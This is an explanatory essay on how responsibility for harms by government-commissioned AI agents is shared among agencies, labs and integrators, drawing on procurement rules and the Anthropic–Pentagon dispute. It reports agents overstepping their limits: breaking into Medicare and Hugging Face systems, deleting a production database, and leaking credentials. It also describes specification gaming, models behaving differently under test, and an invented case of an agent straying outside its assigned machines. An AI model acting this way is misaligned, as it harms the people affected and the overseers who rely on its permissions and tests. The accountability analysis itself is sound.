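# Government and Intelligence Agency Responsibility for Failures of AI Systems They Commissioned

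## The problem, the parties and a worked case

Security and intelligence agencies pay for, adapt and operate artificial intelligence (AI) systems that private companies largely build. When such a system does something that nobody requested and causes harm, it is unsettled who must answer to the people it hurt, to a court or parliament, and sometimes to another government. Contracts, approval procedures, official investigations, lawsuits, legislative oversight and international law each assign part of the responsibility, but most of these predate software that can choose its own steps towards a goal.

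A security agency differs from an ordinary customer because it can have four roles in the same failure. It is the sponsor if it paid for the system and set the requirements. It is the user if its staff run the system and decide what it is allowed to access. It is a victim if the system damages the agency's own records or networks. It may also be the investigator, and often the only one, because the logs of what happened can be stored on classified networks that few outsiders are permitted to use.

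The classified internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks, went down in November 2026. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reported that the agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" but gave no further detail about the cause. The director of national intelligence attributed the outage to maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that an unnamed source confirmed this explanation, and that it remained unknown whether AI had played a part in the underlying vulnerability. No public evidence ties an AI system to the outage, but people outside the government have only the word of officials and anonymous insiders.

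### The parties

A *commissioning agency* ("the agency") is a military, intelligence or other security body that funds, orders, adapts or operates an AI system. A *laboratory* is the company that trains the underlying AI model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Agencies and laboratories have become closely tied in the United States. In 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) announced contracts with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic was not among the eight, after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

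An *integrator* is the contractor that connects a model to an agency's data, tools and networks. A laboratory's model can therefore reach a government through another company's product. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen names Palantir, a US data-analysis company, as the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the UK Ministry of Defence. An *evaluator* is a body that tests a model it did not build. It may be public, like the UK's AI Security Institute, or private.

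These roles overlap in real projects. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA. They guide the agency's use of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and customise it for specific applications. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, and Anthropic did not comment. If the account is right, Anthropic's staff are doing some of an integrator's work on the agency's premises, and the agency influences how the product develops. After a failure, it could be hard to establish whether Anthropic or the NSA proposed a given change.

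### Models, training and agents

An AI *model* of the kind at issue here is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and produces an output, which depends on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. During *training*, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of examples and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the results. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of success, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows, and they cannot simply work out those rules by inspecting the numbers afterwards.

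*Fine-tuning* is a further, shorter round of training on a working model with a narrower aim, such as making it better at reading network logs or less likely to refuse requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements in models' capabilities come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. An agency that asks for a fine-tuned version is therefore asking for a change in how the model behaves, which is more than choosing options on a finished product.

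An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human input between them. Suppose the task is to find intruders on a network. The model proposes a first action, such as listing the latest logins. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, outside sources of data, a memory and a planning routine. People decide which permissions the agent holds, and so how much damage a bad step can do. An agent may act before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if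 somebody acts on it.

Security agencies have moved some way towards agents, though public sources do not show how far. Around the time of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, a former Pentagon official said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used the company's model more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. By May, a Pentagon official expected tools that can find and patch software flaws without human oversight to become more standard (Defense One, 2026). According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis expects the agency's analytic software to include AI "co-workers" within a couple of years, which would help draft key judgments.

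### Three kinds of failure

An agent can fail through plain error, such as missing an intruder or raising an alarm over harmless traffic. Everyone agrees on what it should have done in such cases. Engineers can measure these failures against the *specification*, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as the specific definition of desired system behaviour.

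Misuse, by contrast, occurs when someone steals the agent or manipulates it into serving their own ends. That person is usually an outsider, but the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of a malicious insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, destroying a record of who has been on the network.

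*Emergent behaviour* is conduct that no one specified or requested and that arises from training, the agent's working environment, or both. The agent pursues its task, often skilfully, in a way that nobody wanted. The same guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Engineers call this specification gaming. The instruction left out something that any human administrator would have taken for granted, and the agent met its goal by exploiting the omission. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small real example. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it booked them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

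(The guidance itself uses "emergent" more narrowly, for abilities that designers did not foresee, and files the uptime example under "goal misalignment". For the purpose of deciding who answers, what the two have in common matters more: nobody asked for the conduct.)

Emergent behaviour is the subject here because it removes the usual starting points for assigning responsibility. After an error, investigators can compare the result with the specification, and after misuse, there is a culprit. But when an agent does its job by unwanted means, it may have met its specification, and there may be no attacker. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, named emergent behaviours and accountability gaps together when it announced the joint guidance.

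Sorting a real incident into one of these kinds can be difficult. In May, an agent working for PocketOS, a company that sells software to automotive businesses, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and responded by deleting an entire production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that, according to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. One could classify this as a blunder or as an agent removing an obstacle. The choice affects whether one looks for fault in the quality of the product or in the limits that people set on it.

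### Four meanings of responsibility

Calling someone "responsible" for a failure can mean that they caused it, in that a choice they made affected what happened. Many people can cause the same harm, some of them innocently. *Causal tracing* is the work of finding out which choices, by whom, made a system behave as it did.

It can also mean that they deserve blame, which depends on what they knew or should have known and what they could have done about it. Some philosophers argue that learning machines will cause harms for which no person fairly deserves blame, a claim known as the responsibility gap.

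*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to repair it. It does not always follow blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself, and a person who clearly did wrong may owe nothing because the law bars the claim.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It can begin before anybody knows the cause of a failure. Stone (2026) emphasizes this in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, which discusses an OpenAI agent that, during an internal test, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion 54 days later. Stone accepts that the company did not intend what its software did. His complaint is about what the company owed the Australian government once it knew, and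 that complaint would stand even if nobody at OpenAI were to blame for the break-in.

Public argument tends to treat the four as one. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told the Daily Caller News Foundation for *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* that whoever releases an agent should answer for the harm it causes, as a dog's owner does for a bite: "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue.'" This has merit as a liability rule, because an injured person need not wait for a verdict on who deserves blame. It works less well for a commissioned system, where ownership is itself in dispute. One company trained the system, another released it, and a government agency had asked for it to be less cautious.

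### The worked case

The following case is invented.

An agency pays a laboratory to adapt its model into an agent that hunts for intruders on computer networks. The contract requires a detection rate of 95% and does not cover the agent's other conduct. During development the agency finds that the model refuses too many requests. Defending a network involves probing it for weaknesses much as an attacker would, and laboratories commonly train their models to refuse such work. The agency asks for a version that refuses fewer requests, and the laboratory supplies one. The laboratory also warns the agency that in 2 of 500 test runs the agent acted on machines outside its assigned list for that run.

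The agency goes ahead, and an integrator installs the agent with administrator credentials, which let it read, change or delete almost anything on the network. Later, while tracing a suspected intrusion, the agent copies the agency's records to a server that outsiders can read, and it disrupts systems that do not belong to the agency. Nobody asked it to do either, and no attacker had tampered with it.

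Four parties suffer harm:

| Injured party | Harm | Connection with the project |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Exposure of its own records | Ordered the agent and operates it |
| A domestic company | A $40 million loss from the disruption | None |
| A service member | Physical injury when a system on a military base fails | Serves the government that operates the agent |
| A company in an allied country | Disruption of its systems | None, and it lives under another state's law |

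The agent may have succeeded on the only measure in the contract, since the facts given here include no missed intrusion. The warning is also less reassuring than it may have sounded. An agent that strayed in two of 500 test runs would stray about four times in every 1,000 runs in service if it behaved the same way. It may behave differently, though. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more commonly distinguish between a test and real use, which makes testing before release a weaker guide than it was.

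No one in this case does anything outlandish, although the integrator's choice goes against the joint guidance, which the NSA co-wrote. Under that guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that hunts intruders on a security agency's network could hardly do its job within those limits.

A check of the news up to 18 November 2026 found no publicly confirmed case that matches this one in full, though parts of it have happened. In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The company later disclosed that its agents had accessed data on US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. In the Hugging Face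 and Medicare incidents, the agents were running the company's own tests, which no security agency had ordered.

The nearest match is an allegation. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays a WIRED magazine investigation published on 29 October 2026. According to the investigation, a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon computing environment that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations. If they are true, the agency was a victim of an agent it had never commissioned. The kind of failure is also uncertain.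 A US standards body had flagged the outside website for a flaw that could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent, but no public evidence shows that anyone exploited it.

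## How an agency comes to share in making an AI system

The agency in the worked case had a laboratory adapt a model for it rather than buying a finished product. Agencies take part in AI projects in many other ways, from giving research grants to building systems with their own staff. Their share of responsibility for a failure should depend on how much say each arrangement gives them.

### The scale of US defence contracting

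In 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025). Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million, so the department could spend up to $800 million in total, though actual spending may be much lower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that the Pentagon made these awards as "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most ordinary procurement rules.

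In December 2025 the Pentagon released GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reported that Google's Gemini for Government was the first available. The War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, said the platform had 1.3 million users by May 2026. It had 1.7 million, in a workforce of 3 million, when Fortune (2026) reported the addition of military versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

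In the May 2026 agreements, eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks for "lawful operational use". The department gave no prices. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight already had permission to run their technology on those networks.

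### Four powers

These sums and user counts are a poor guide to how far the Pentagon shaped the systems it pays for. A better guide is whether an agency could have specified, inspected, changed or stopped a system before it failed. To *specify* a system is to set out in advance what it must do and must never do. To *inspect* it is to see how it was made, how it performed in tests and what it did in use. To *change* it is to alter the model, its instructions or its permissions, or to have someone else alter them. To *stop* it is to refuse or end the agency's own use of it, although the laboratory may go on selling the same model to everybody else.

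The table sets out how far each power usually extends. A particular contract can grant more or less, and the ranking is rough.

| Form of involvement | Specify | Inspect | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The question and the milestones | Results that researchers report | The direction of later work | Its own funding |
| Equity investment | Little | What the company shows its investors | Little | Further investment |
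| Purchase of a commercial model | The choice of product and any terms it can negotiate | Outputs and the vendor's documents | Settings and permissions | Its own use |
| Version for classified networks | Security conditions and permitted uses | Its own logs, but seldom the training | Access and permissions; the model only through the laboratory | Use on its networks |
| Joint development | Goals, limits and tests | Whatever the agreement opens to it | The design, together with its partner | The project |
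| System the agency builds | Everything it builds | Everything it builds, but not a bought model inside | The same | The whole system |
| Testing by a government evaluator | The tests | What the laboratory opens to it | Nothing | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires its approval |

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, pay outside researchers to work on hard problems. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions a collaboration with DARPA to help cyber defenders. A research funder picks the problem and can withdraw the money. But once researchers publish a method, anyone can build on it for purposes the funder never considered.

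In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that the CIA helped set up in 1999, buys stakes in young companies whose products might be useful to intelligence agencies. A small shareholder usually cannot dictate how a product works, and may have less say over it than an organization that funds research. If an agency also pays the company to adapt its product, the terms of that work matter more than the shares.

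A commercial model may keep changing after an agency buys it. GAO found that most of the contracts it reviewed in depth were for services, in which the vendor provides the AI on a continuing basis, and that developers constantly update their models. An agency could therefore approve one version and later be running another. But it can often stop using the service easily. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that under a government-wide agreement of October 2026 for Anthropic's Claude models, agencies pay for what they use and commit to no minimum.

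Moving a model onto a classified network shifts some control from the laboratory to the agency. The agency decides who may use the model there, which records it can reach and who sees the logs, and the laboratory's engineers may be unable to watch what it does. The laboratory still controls the training, but the Senate bill that Vincent describes would give the Pentagon more insight into it. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who has access to their model weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model), along with past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions". They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

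An agency's power to stop using a model can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Anthropic was at first the only one of the Pentagon's original GenAI.mil partners whose models also worked in its classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir. An agency that depends on one supplier has no replacement ready if it switches the model off. Explaining the eight agreements, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it irresponsible to rely on any one partner, DefenseScoop reported. He was concerned about a supplier that would not work on the Pentagon's terms, but having several suppliers also makes it easier to withdraw a model that fails.

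Project Griffin, an Army pilot with Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology, is a small example of joint development. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that the Army wants an autonomous platform to help defend its networks, and that a new Army project office will run the pilot. The two companies' work is worth a combined $2.6 million, just over 1% of the ceiling on one of the 2025 contracts. Yet the Army may have far more influence over this system than over a general-purpose model it rents.

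Agencies also build agents themselves, usually on top of somebody else's model. Defence officials used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, according to DefenseScoop (2026). MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that a team from the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, working with soldiers at Fort Campbell, built an agent that cut a cyber-security task from 100 hours to 15. When an agency builds an agent in-house this way, it writes the instructions and chooses the tools and permissions, but it did not train the model and knows little more about the training than any other customer.

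Government testing differs from these forms because an evaluator can learn a great deal about a model without helping to make it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, works with agencies and companies to assess the security of commercial systems. An evaluator should be responsible for the quality of its tests and for reporting what it found, but not for a deployment decision it had no power to block.

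### How far responsibility should follow

An agency should answer for what it could have specified, inspected, changed or stopped, whether or not it did so. An agency that buys a commercial model chooses the product and what to connect it to, so it should answer for those choices even if it knows nothing about how the model was trained. If it asked for a change to the model, it should also answer for the risks it could have foreseen from that change. The laboratory remains responsible for what only it could see or change.

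Under this rule, an agency might ask for fewer test results or leave its requirements vague so that it could later say it had no control. The powers an agency could reasonably have obtained should therefore count as well. A customer as large as the Pentagon can often get terms that a small business cannot, so it should not benefit from lacking a right to inspect if it never asked for one.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, observe that industry now leads much of the development of the UK's military AI. Companies have no duty to ensure that their products comply with the law of armed conflict, but the state may deploy only systems that do. If the Ministry of Defence waits to see what industry offers, it may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out exactly what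 its legal obligations require and tell companies early. A state that could have done this but did not has a weak claim that the resulting system was someone else's design.

Responsibility arguably should not be tied so closely to control, because a funder who controls nothing may still have created the risk. Suppose an agency pays for research into software that finds and exploits security flaws, the researchers publish their method, and a criminal uses it. The agency could not have stopped the criminal, but the method might not have existed without its money. The agency's lack of control is then part of the problem, because it paid for something dangerous without keeping any way to contain it.

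The strength of this objection depends on whether the work would have happened anyway. For general-purpose models, it probably would have. GAO cites a Stanford University estimate that corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion in 2024 alone. The combined ceiling of the four Pentagon contracts is about 0.3% of that, and the laboratories had powerful models before the contracts existed. The objection is much stronger where an agency is the only customer for an unusual capability, such as an agent that attacks networks without supervision. By paying for such a capability, the agency chooses to create a risk, and it should answer for whether it examined the danger first, though holding it responsible for every later use would go too far.

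### Requirements that nobody wrote

GAO's April 2026 study is the best public account of how agencies use their power to set specifications. It covered the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The auditors examined 13 acquisitions in depth, none of them at Commerce, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. They picked the four Pentagon projects from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities because the Pentagon, unlike most agencies, does not have to publish an inventory. The sample cannot show how common a problem is. It includes a project at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, but none from the CIA or NSA.

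GAO distinguishes two ways a purchase can begin. In an *agency-directed* acquisition, the agency decides what it needs and looks for a supplier. In a *vendor-driven* one, a company offers an AI capability that the agency had not required. For example, GSA acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. The agency-directed route is slower but produces contract terms that reflect the agency's needs. The vendor-driven route brings in new technology faster, but if the purchase includes no terms about AI, the agency runs a higher risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

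A vendor-driven purchase leaves the agency with less to enforce, because a claim against a supplier usually requires a broken promise. If the vendor described its own product and the agency never specified in writing how the product must behave, the vendor may not have broken any promise. The agency can still complain or cancel, but it will find it harder to show that the vendor failed to deliver, particularly if the product does everything in the sales description and also does something harmful.

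Agencies can also put themselves in the same position through their own contracting decisions. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven, which analyses imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess, without well-defined requirements because it prioritized speed. They then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, and they are adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract because a new contract would have taken too long. Under the existing contract, FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

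GAO also found that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and so were not ready to share them with other agencies. Their policies did not require them to collect these lessons. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm and flood damage was poor at telling different types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Until they do, an official may buy a system without knowing about a fault that others in the agency have already found. That may excuse the official, but the agency can hardly call the resulting failure unforeseeable.

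### Proposals for state-led development

Some people want the government to take charge of developing the most advanced AI, which would give it all four powers. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" such AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes this in a critique of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for nationalising the AI companies, which he sees as deeply dangerous and as embedding themselves in the security state.

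The Commission's phrase states a goal but does not make anyone accountable if the programme's product does harm. Nationalisation would change who owns the companies, but a legislature would still have to decide who investigates a failure and who compensates the victims. If the state led development, an agency could at least no longer claim that a private company had made the important decisions. But the builder, the user and the investigator could then all belong to the same government, with secrecy rules protecting each of them.

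The atomic bomb project is also a limited precedent. The US government initiated and oversaw it and understood the science involved, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. Owning an AI laboratory would give officials access to its data, models and engineers, but they could not read a trained model's rules directly from its numbers. Contractors would probably still be involved. Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("Artificial Intelligence Is Not the New 'Manhattan Project'"), cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors. A state AI programme that worked the same way would still have to divide responsibility between officials and companies.

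### Where the worked case belongs

The hypothetical agency's involvement falls between an adapted version and joint development. It had the power to specify but specified only the detection rate, when it could also have required the agent to stay within its assigned list of machines. It had some power to inspect, since the laboratory told it about the two stray runs and it could have asked for the full logs before going ahead. Nothing in the facts suggests that it could examine the training.

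The agency had considerable power to change the system. It obtained a model that refused fewer requests, and it could have told the integrator to install the agent with narrower credentials or stopped the project at any point before the harm. The agency should therefore bear most of the responsibility for putting this agent on this network with so much access. The integrator shares responsibility for the choice of credentials. The laboratory should answer for how it adapted the model and for how thoroughly it investigated the two stray runs, because it was best placed to find out why they happened. The two companies and the service member had none of the four powers.

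## What the contract settles and what it leaves open

The agency in the worked case could have used the contract to require its agent to stay on its assigned machines. A contract lets the parties decide in advance who will bear a loss. It binds only those who sign it, so the company that lost $40 million cannot normally enforce a promise that the laboratory made to the agency. The agency can enforce that promise, so the exposure of its own records is a good test of how much a contract achieves.

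### How a contract moves risk

A supplier that falls short of the *specification* is in breach, and usually has to fix the product or give money back. But an agency that dictates a design takes on the risk that the design does not work. In a 1918 case, a builder named Spearin moved a storm sewer according to the government's plans, and the sewer later broke and flooded the site where he was building a dry dock. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996), a contractor who must follow the government's plans is not responsible for defects in them.

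*Acceptance* is the customer's formal decision to take delivery, after which it loses most of its rights to reject the product. A *warranty* is a promise about quality that can last beyond acceptance. *Limits on liability* restrict what the supplier owes if the product fails, and they often exclude consequential damages, the losses a faulty product causes beyond its own cost. An *indemnity* is one party's promise to cover another's losses or legal claims. The contract may also give one side the right to change or withdraw the model.

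A conventional US weapons contract follows the government's procurement regulations in detail. The same regulations let an agency buy commercial products on close to ordinary market terms. The parties negotiate nearly everything in a prototype agreement, the "other transaction" that the Pentagon used for its four AI awards in 2025. The usual positions are as follows, though individual contracts vary.

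| Term | Conventional weapons contract | Commercial terms | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The government's detailed requirements | The vendor's product description, plus whatever the agency adds | Goals and milestones that the parties negotiate |
| Acceptance | Formal inspection; afterwards the government can object mainly to hidden defects or fraud | Mostly the vendor's own quality checks, with a limited time to object | Often the completion of a milestone |
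| Warranty | Whatever the contract lists | Fitness for ordinary use and for the purpose in the contract | None unless the parties write one |
| Limits on liability | The government usually bears damage to its own property after acceptance | No consequential damages unless an express warranty provides for them | Open to negotiation |
| Indemnity from the government | Only under a special statute | The same | The same |
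| Change or withdrawal | The government can order changes within the contract's scope, and can end it | Changes need both sides' consent; the government can end the contract | Open to negotiation |

Weapons contracts give the government limited protection once it has accepted a product. Procurement rules have long relieved contractors of most liability for later damage to government property, unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith. They do so because the government is big enough to absorb such losses, and suppliers would otherwise buy insurance and add the premiums to their prices. The government's main protection comes before acceptance, from detailed requirements and the tests a product must pass. An agency that buys AI on commercial terms or as a prototype may give up much of this early protection without gaining a better claim after acceptance.

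An agency can still negotiate strict terms in a prototype agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on the 2025 agreements, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the laboratories test data and briefings on its operations, and the laboratories forecast the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the dangers of their own products. Even so, this exchange creates a record of which failures the agency had been told to expect.

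The right to order changes is of little use if only the supplier can make them. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon therefore seeks intellectual-property rights that would let it modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the original contractor. It learned this from weapons such as the F-22 fighter, which it had fewer options for maintaining because it lacked rights to technical data. Trope also points out that the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute with the government, which commercial customers seldom demand. A laboratory bound by that clause could not stop work because it disliked how an agency was using its model. A prototype agreement imposes this duty only if the parties include it.

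### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic signed its agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, its usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Rosen notes that the Trump administration accepted these restrictions when it awarded the contract. The policy was otherwise permissive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, enforce the policy by technical means, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

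In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier, giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services (Department of War, 2026). Such a clause lets the agency use a model for anything the law permits, even if the laboratory's own policy forbids it. Hegseth also wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not do quite what people want.

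Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to serve national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

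The Pentagon's argument was partly about democracy. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations, when the law already set the limits. Michael added a practical objection. He said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit, and he warned that it might disable or alter its model during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he said on CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers.

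Anthropic set a limit on lethal autonomous warfare because it believed Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, and on domestic surveillance because it believed existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The claim about reliability resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product is unfit for a certain job, which a supplier is well placed to give. The claim about surveillance law is a political judgement, so Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives is stronger there. Michael's fear of sabotage was the weakest part of the government's case. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

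Two courts reached different results because they applied different statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The statute before her concerned the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the government's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That designation was made under a statute that covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform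 certain tasks. It considered Anthropic's motive irrelevant because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review goes further, suggesting that the ruling could apply to a software company simply because it can cut off a customer for non-payment or send out updates. If so, a company could be excluded for holding ordinary contract rights to change or withdraw its product.

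Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one covering nearly every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked move to other models. The ruling does not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude.

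Rosen argues that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or reopened it to competition. Either would have given it a supplier that accepted its terms. The designation also showed the remaining laboratories that if they insisted on a limit, they could lose the business of other defence contractors as well as the contract itself.

### What follows when an agency removes the limits

An "any lawful use" clause lets the agency choose what to use the model for, so the agency should answer for that choice. If the Pentagon had used Claude for lethal autonomous warfare after Anthropic's warning, it could hardly have blamed Anthropic when the model proved unreliable. The laboratory would still be responsible for how it trained the model, for whether it disclosed known faults, and for defects that would appear in any use.

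A clause allowing any lawful use may even weaken the agency's claim against its supplier. A warranty that a product is fit for a particular purpose is useful only if the parties have named the purpose. A laboratory that agrees to any lawful use has not promised that its model will do every lawful job well. An agency that wants that promise has to specify which jobs matter and how well the model must do them.

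These clauses govern the purposes that people choose, but an agent's emergent behaviour may involve pursuing a permitted purpose by unwanted means. Hunting intruders on one's own network is lawful, and Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented it, so the worked case could have unfolded the same way with or without an "any lawful use" clause.

The protections OpenAI negotiated have the same gap. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and added wording on surveillance a few days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reproduces the amendment, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* gives a further sentence, under which the limit prohibits "deliberate" tracking or monitoring. If an agent collected Americans' personal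 data as a step in another task, without anyone asking it to, the Pentagon could argue that it had complied with the agreement. Outsiders cannot check whether another clause covers this. The Intercept (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI had denied any obligation to share the contract language.

Usage limits in a contract seem to be a weak safeguard, because a laboratory cannot see whether an agency obeys them. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. The limits still serve as a warning, because they put on record that the laboratory considers a use unsafe. A laboratory that gives up the limits should therefore keep the warning in the contract.

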